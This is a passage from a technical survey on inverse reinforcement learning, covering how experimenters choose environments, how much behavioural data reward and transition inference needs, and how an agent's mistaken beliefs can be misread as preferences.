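| Regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets, using several environments mattered far more than how the experimenter chose them. These sets were less varied than intended, with an average second principal angle of about 2°, compared with about 33° in the uneven sets. In the uneven sets, active selection reduced the loss by about a third compared with using each environment in turn. It mostly chose environments that resembled many others and the one most unlike the rest.

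The warm-up phase made the results slightly worse. The proof needs it to rule out poor early choices, but in these experiments active selection worked best when it started in the first round. In the uneven sets, a warm-up that took a third of the rounds increased the loss in the ten original environments by about 15%.

In another test, the experimenter could choose among 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. All had the same starting cell and the same three goals, and the agent received a reward for waiting at a goal. Selecting mazes actively from the start took 20 runs to reach the accuracy that using each maze in turn reached in 100 runs.

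The theorem does not predict this advantage, so the case for active selection here comes from the experiment. The reward has 245 unknown weights, one for each cell and action. According to the results on deadlines, an open maze where the agent can wait reveals all of them up to a constant. d_U is therefore much larger than the number of mazes, which makes the bound for active selection weaker than the bound for taking the mazes in turn.

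The experimenter can also plan all the rounds in advance by calculating the information as if the reward were zero. This worked fairly well in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than using each maze in turn. The advantage in the mazes came from adjusting the choice of maze as the estimate improved.

### Why unsolvable mazes were useful

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off all three goals, and active selection often chose these. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give no information. This is nearly true for a strictly optimal agent, which may do anything when all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

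A soft-optimal agent in the same position takes all five actions equally often. Villin and colleagues point out that the experimenter can infer from this even split that all the reachable cells have the same reward. In their experiments λ was 0.05, so if the rewards of two final actions had differed by only 0.05, the agent would have been 2.7 times as likely to take the better one.

In a solvable maze with a valuable goal, the agent tends to go straight to the goal and wait. It visits few cells, and its choices are nearly certain, so p(1 − p) is small. In an open but unsolvable maze, it wanders for all 100 steps and is nearly indifferent throughout. The experimenter learns from this that the empty cells have no special attraction, but learns nothing about the goals. Without knowing this about the empty cells, the experimenter might estimate a slightly too high reward for one of them, which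 could make a policy choose badly in a new maze.

An agent in an unsolvable maze cannot reach the goals, so the maze is not communicating. An experimenter who kept only communicating mazes would have thrown away some of the most informative ones.

### Layouts that hide part of the reward

A teacher who already knows the reward is a useful comparison, because they can choose the examples that convey it best. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study such a teacher in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the learner partway through one.

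They prove that even unlimited feedback of all these kinds in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous. All of this feedback amounts to judging one trajectory at least as good as another. Suppose a change to the reward never affects the difference in return between any two trajectories in the first environment, but sometimes does in a second. Only feedback from the second environment can rule out that change.

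For example, suppose an agent crosses a grid by the route with the lowest total penalty, where each white cell has a penalty of 1 and each grey cell a penalty of 3. In one layout, it must choose between one grey cell and two white ones, and later between one grey cell and four white ones. It takes the white cells the first time and the grey cell the second, so an observer can infer that the grey penalty is between two and four times the white penalty. In a layout that offers only the first choice, even a complete demonstration shows only that the grey penalty is at least twice the white one.

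Larian and colleagues give a similar pair of grids with white and grey cells. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but not the other way round. A learner trained only in the second grid could therefore act suboptimally in the first.

Their teaching method first selects environments that together produce every available constraint on the reward, then selects feedback within them. They generated 50 simple grids and 50 grids with lava, and kept ten of each for testing. Learners taught this way made no errors in the simple test grids and almost none in those with lava, while learners given the same amount of randomly selected feedback did worse. With demonstrations in the simple grids, the method used 4.3 environments on average and random selection used 5.2, so its advantage did not come from using more environments. An experimenter who does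 not know the reward cannot use this method directly, but the results show how much a good selection can achieve.

### Connected and disconnected designs

The best design depends on whether the experimenter can restart the agent, and on whether they can observe its policy or only its runs.

Separate islands are a good choice if the experimenter knows the agent's whole policy or can start a run in any state. Each run can stop after one decision, and the experimenter can interpret that decision without knowing the discount factor. If the starting state is fixed but the experimenter can change the transitions, they can make every action in the starting state lead to the state of interest and offer the choice being tested there. This still takes a separate run for each choice and a different environment for each state of interest.

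If the experimenter can restart the agent only at random, they can keep the islands and tell the agent about the restarts. They should not replace the restarts with an optional return action, because the agent would then take the value of returning into account.

If the agent has only one long run and no restarts, a connected design is usually better. A communicating environment with a small diameter allows the agent to face the same choices many times, but a strictly optimal agent may settle into one loop and ignore the rest. The design therefore works best with a soft-optimal agent, or with occasional random moves that take the agent elsewhere. The states should also be linked when the reward depends only on the state and there is no deadline. In a connected design, the experimenter also needs to know the discount factor, because each choice reflects everything that may follow from it.

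An experimenter who can only choose from an existing set of environments has no reason to exclude disconnected ones in advance. They can calculate the information in each environment from the agent's starting state, so states the agent cannot reach add nothing. If changing the environment is difficult, they can observe many runs before each change. In deterministic environments, the bound of Villin and colleagues allows up to d_U × H² runs per round, where d_U is the number of directions to learn and H is the number of decisions in a run. With ten directions and 100 decisions per run, this is 100,000 runs.

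All these designs also assume that the agent knows how each new environment works. If the agent has wrong beliefs about the transitions, it may choose sensibly between outcomes that it expects but the experimenter did not offer.

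## Collecting enough behaviour

The tests in the previous sections assume a known policy, and most also assume known dynamics. In practice, an observer usually has a record of states and actions and must estimate the policy, and sometimes the dynamics, from it. Whether the environment is communicating matters a great deal for this estimation, because a single uninterrupted run can cover an environment only if the agent can keep returning to every part of it.

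### What one long run reveals

Cao and colleagues estimate both quantities by counting. They estimate π(a|s) as the number of times the agent took action a in state s, divided by the number of times it visited s. They estimate T(s'|s,a) as the number of times action a in s led to s', divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. Both estimates converge to the true values if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.

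In any communicating environment, a soft-optimal agent takes every available action in every state infinitely often. Its Markov chain is irreducible, so it keeps returning to every state. Each action's probability in a given state is positive and stays the same from visit to visit, so the agent also keeps taking every action there.

The converse holds too. If a run passes through both s and s' infinitely often, the agent must be able to get from each to the other. So communicating is exactly the condition the observer needs when watching one run of a soft-optimal agent without resets. In an environment that is only weakly communicating, the agent leaves some states for good, so the observer sees only finitely many choices there, however long the run lasts.

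A communicating environment does not guarantee enough behaviour if the agent is strictly optimal. The agent may settle into one loop, as in the three-state world, and even in the states it visits, the observer never sees where its other actions lead. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a run shows at most 20 of the 100 state-action pairs unless some actions tie for best.

Rare actions are also a problem with soft-optimal agents. If an agent takes an action on only 1% of its visits to a state, there is a 37% chance that the action will not appear in 100 visits.

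### How long a run may have to be

A chain of 11 states, numbered 0 to 10, shows how slow coverage can be. In each state the agent can step forward or fall back to state 0, except that stepping forward from state 10 leaves it in state 10. The chain is communicating, with a diameter of 10. All its states are linked, because the agent always chooses between state 0 and the next state. So in principle, one long run of a soft-optimal agent determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

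Suppose the agent steps forward with probability p in every state, and let E(k) be the expected number of steps from state 0 to state k. To reach state k + 1, the agent must first reach k and then take one more step, which sends it back to the start with probability 1 − p. Therefore

E(k+1) = E(k) + 1 + (1 − p) E(k+1), which gives E(k+1) = (E(k) + 1)/p.

If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the expected times to reach states 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 6 and 14 steps, rising to 2,046 for state 10. If it steps forward one time in ten, they are 10, 110 and 1,110 steps, rising to about 11 billion for state 10. An agent that steps forward nine times in ten reaches state 10 in about 19 steps on average.

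The slow agent need not have extreme preferences. With λ = 1, it steps forward one time in ten if falling back has a Q value 2.2 higher. A run therefore contains plenty of information about the states an agent likes but very little about those it mildly avoids. The diameter doesn't reflect this problem, because it is calculated for an agent that is trying to reach the other end.

### Resets, starting states and queries

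An observer who controls where runs begin, or who can question the agent, can collect enough data in far fewer steps. The table shows roughly how many steps are needed to observe 100 choices in state 10.

| Method | Agent steps forward half the time | Agent steps forward one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| Runs of 11 decisions from state 0 | 1.1 million | 11 trillion |
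| One-decision runs from random states | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| One-decision runs from state 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Observer goes to state 10 and asks | 110 | 110 |

Restarting the agent in the same place makes the problem worse here, because it cuts off runs partway along the chain. Such restarts help when the environment has one-way doors or absorbing states, where a single run would get stuck. They let the observer see the early choices again, but they do not make distant states easier to reach.

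The environment doesn't need to be communicating if the observer can start runs in chosen states, or if the starting states vary enough to include every state of interest. Economists often get this variation from records of many people who began in different circumstances, but they must then assume that these people share a reward. Neither method makes the agent take an action it dislikes. To find out where such an action leads, the observer has to try it or get the agent to try it.

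In the last row of the table, the observer moves through the environment and asks at each state what the agent would do there. This works even with a strictly optimal agent that would never go to state 10 itself, if it can say what it would do there. A person giving directions can usually do this, but an experimenter studying an animal would have to put the animal in the state and watch.

### How much data the guarantees require

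In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) consider an observer with almost unlimited access. The observer has a generative model, which means it can try any action in any state and see a random next state, without first having to reach the state where it tries the action. It can also ask what the agent would do in any state. The agent is strictly optimal and always gives the same answer for a given state.

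The aim is to estimate the set of all rewards that fit the agent's policy. More data makes this estimate more accurate but doesn't shrink the true set, so the ambiguity described in earlier sections remains.

Metelli and colleagues proved that, for every reward that truly fits, some reward in the estimated set is close to it. For each state and action, the two rewards differ by at most the sum of two terms, one for errors in the policy and one for errors in the transitions. If the agent always gives the same answer when asked about a given state, the policy term disappears after one question per state. The transition term is γ times the error in the expected value of the next state, and it shrinks slowly.

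For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to either of two states whose values differ by 10. After 100 tries, the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.05, so at γ = 0.9 the error in the estimated reward is typically about 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is nearly half the range.

For agents with a deadline, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a lower bound on the number of samples that any method needs in the worst case, even with a generative model. With S states, A actions and H decisions per run, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, the number is of the order of

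(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. When S is large, the bound grows with S²A, which is the number of transition probabilities the observer has to estimate.

A generative model is unrealistic outside a simulator. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), the observer instead explores in runs of H decisions from a fixed start, and learns which action the agent would take in each state the observer visits. The paper's algorithm, AceIRL, calculates how uncertain the reward still is for each state and action. The simplest version treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. The full version plans to reduce the uncertainty that will remain after the next batch of runs, and ignores policies that the data already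 show to be poor.

In the worst case, AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards of limited size, the same as the bound Lindner and colleagues derive for uniform sampling with a generative model. AceIRL doesn't need a communicating environment, because a state the observer can't reach from the start has no effect on a policy that begins there. In Lindner and colleagues' simulations, however, having to travel to states often increased the number of samples needed. The table gives the average number needed to find a reasonably good policy.

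| Environment | Uniform sampling with a generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 48 |
| Random transitions | 22 | 22 | 21 |

When the transitions were random, how the observer explored made almost no difference. In Four Paths, the observer could learn about each of four long paths only by following it. There, AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration when it updated its plan every 50 runs, but over five times as many as uniform sampling with a generative model. When it updated its plan every 200 runs, it needed 16,160 samples, only slightly fewer than random exploration.

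In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) object that the accuracy measure behind this guarantee takes too little account of the estimated transitions. They give examples in which recovery is perfect by this measure but the estimated rewards are far from the ones that actually fit. The guarantee is therefore better evidence that AceIRL finds a good policy than that it finds the right set of rewards.

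Zhao and colleagues also study an observer who has a fixed set of records and can't collect more. Their algorithm is designed to underestimate rewards in states with few records, so that a policy trained on the estimates doesn't favour those states. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), the algorithm needs at most on the order of H⁴S²C*/ε² runs. Here C* is a concentrability coefficient, which is large if the policy under evaluation often visits states that rarely appear in the records.

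An agent's records are thus well suited to evaluating policies similar to its own. In the 11-state chain, a policy that always steps forward reaches state 10 after ten steps. An agent that chooses each step by tossing a coin does so in one run out of 1,024, so its records provide very little evidence of how good the always-forward policy is.

These results concern strictly optimal agents. For soft-optimal agents, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee that, unlike their earlier one, does not require every policy to visit every state. It assumes known dynamics, a deadline, n independent runs, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. It also assumes that any change in the weights would change the agent's behaviour.

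They then prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. If transitions are deterministic and the agent's reward is such a sum, the squared error is about λd/n, and no method can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors.

The guarantee needs no coverage assumption because it gives less weight to errors that have little effect on behaviour. This weighting does not reduce the data needed to learn about rarely visited states. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 starts in state 0 of the chain and makes 11 decisions per run, and that all rewards are zero. It reaches state 10 in one run out of 1,024, so estimating the reward there with a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 100,000 runs, even if the observer knows all the other rewards.

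### Inferring transitions from choices

An observer who can see where each action leads can estimate the transitions by counting. Counting gives no information about actions the agent never takes, or about what the agent believes the transitions to be. To learn about either, the observer has to infer it from the agent's choices, using rewards or goals that are already known.

This is easiest if the observer can read the agent's Q values, as is possible with some artificial agents. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that Q(s,a) is the average worth of the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. If transitions are deterministic, a single goal is usually enough, because the observer only has to find the state whose worth matches Q(s,a). If they are random, each goal provides one equation for each state and action,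 so the observer generally needs as many different goals as there are states. Neither case requires the states to be connected in any particular way.

In practice, fewer goals can be enough. In a simulated building with four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the transitions almost perfectly from one goal when moves were deterministic, from four when there was wind, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported.

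An observer who sees only choices learns less. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) supposes that the observer knows every optimal action in every state for every possible state-action reward. Even this knowledge does not determine the transition probabilities. In an environment with n states where every transition has positive probability, the transition probabilities consistent with it form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions. If each state has m actions, this is 1/m of the dimensions the observer started with. With 20 states and five actions, 380 of 1,900 dimensions remain.

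Two states, X and Y, are enough to show why. Suppose γ = 0.5, and the agent can take action a or action b in either state:

| | Chance of switching state after a | Chance of switching state after b |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50% | 75% |
| World 2 | 30% | 50% |

In World 2 the agent switches less often, so an advantage of being in one state lasts longer. For any policy and any state-action reward, the difference in value between X and Y is 1.25 times as large as in World 1. But choosing b instead of a raises the chance of switching by only 20 percentage points, compared with 25 in World 1. Since 1.25 × 20 = 25, the two effects cancel, and the comparison between a and b is always the same in both worlds. Batra's formula implies that a soft-optimal agent would also choose a and b in the same proportions in both worlds. The ambiguity remains even though both worlds are communicating.

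Rewards that depend on the next state do resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that taking a in X gives a reward of 1 if the agent switches to Y and −0.7 if it stays, and that all other rewards are 0. The average reward for a in X is 0.15 in World 1 and −0.19 in World 2, so an optimal agent takes a in the first world and b in the second. Batra proved that optimal behaviour under such rewards determines the transitions in every state with at least two actions. State-only rewards reveal less than state-action rewards. In one of his two-state examples, the agent takes whichever action is more likely to lead to the better state, so its choices show the order of the probabilities but not their values.

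Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, learn more from an agent's behaviour by giving it more complicated goals. They assume a finite, communicating environment with fixed dynamics and at least two actions. The agent must be reasonably good at goals made up of several subgoals in sequence. The observer offers it a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its first action which one is more achievable.

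For example, an agent might try action a in state s 100 times and choose between two goals, arriving in s' at most k times or arriving there more than k times. If a competent agent changes from the second goal to the first when k is about 30, the probability that a leads from s to s' is about 0.3. Goals like this need a communicating environment because the agent has to get back to s before each try.

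If n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, the error in a transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 100, δ = 0 and P = 0.3, this is 0.065. With P = 0.001, it is 0.0045, more than four times P, so the method cannot establish whether a rare transition exists. An agent that is good only at goals it can achieve in a single step reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

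Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n.

This is consistent with Batra's result, because a goal can specify which state should come next and how often, but a state-action reward cannot. The method recovers the true dynamics because an agent has to take them into account to succeed. Richens and colleagues show that if the observer assumes only that the agent acts sensibly according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

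### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

Rawat and Rust describe choices as maximising expected reward given the agent's beliefs about what its actions will lead to. An observer who uses the true dynamics instead of those beliefs will attribute the agent's mistakes to its preferences.

Suppose that C leads back to A in the three-state world, but a soft-optimal agent believes that C leads to B, as in the original version. The agent's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so it goes from A to B 64% of the time. An observer who knows where C leads, and assumes the agent knows too, calculates that B's reward is 0.64 higher than C's, when it is actually 1 lower. The error comes from the observer's false assumption about the agent, so watching the agent for longer makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

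If the reward can depend on the action, behaviour in one environment cannot reveal a mistaken belief about the dynamics, because every belief about them fits the observed policy under some reward.

People who explain behaviour face the same ambiguity. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's choice of where to eat without being told what it knew. They suggested, for example, that it preferred one donut shop to another, that it didn't know the other shop was open, or that it wrongly believed a noodle shop was open. Explanations based on preferences or false beliefs received higher ratings than those based on inconsistent planning, but no one could tell from the choices alone which explanation was right.

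Correcting an agent's belief is one way to separate its beliefs from its preferences. If the agent in the three-state world learns that C leads to A, it should go to B only 29% of the time. An agent that already knew this and preferred B would still go there 64% of the time.

The observer can also add a known reward. Suppose both agents receive an extra 1 for each visit to A. The mistaken agent thinks the route through B returns it to A sooner, so it now goes to B 72% of the time. The agent with correct beliefs knows both routes take two steps, so the added reward doesn't affect its choice. This test doesn't change the agent's beliefs, which is useful if the observer wants to study them further. It depends on the agent understanding the added reward and valuing it as the observer expects.

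Some methods estimate the agent's beliefs directly. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) treats actions that look like errors as nearly optimal under the person's own idea of how the controls work. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this gave a more accurate model of what people intended. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies a similar idea to a simulated foraging animal that can't see the whole state of its world. The method recovered values close to those the simulated animal used. It could also test for superstitions, such as a belief that two independent food sources are related. Both methods assume that only certain mistakes are possible, so any other mistake could still look like a preference.

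Asking the agent what it believes is also useful, but a correct belief does not always lead to a sensible action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports on 200 runs by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model, in a grid world. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. A false belief cannot explain these moves, and a preference for walls is implausible. A reward inferred from the model's choices predicted 45% of the actions it chose after reasoning and 29% of those it chose without reasoning.

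A soft-optimal agent that can learn will eventually correct many of its mistakes in a communicating environment, because it keeps trying every action. A strictly optimal agent may never do so. If it wrongly believes that C is a dead end, it never goes there to find out, and the observer records the same behaviour as for an agent that dislikes C.
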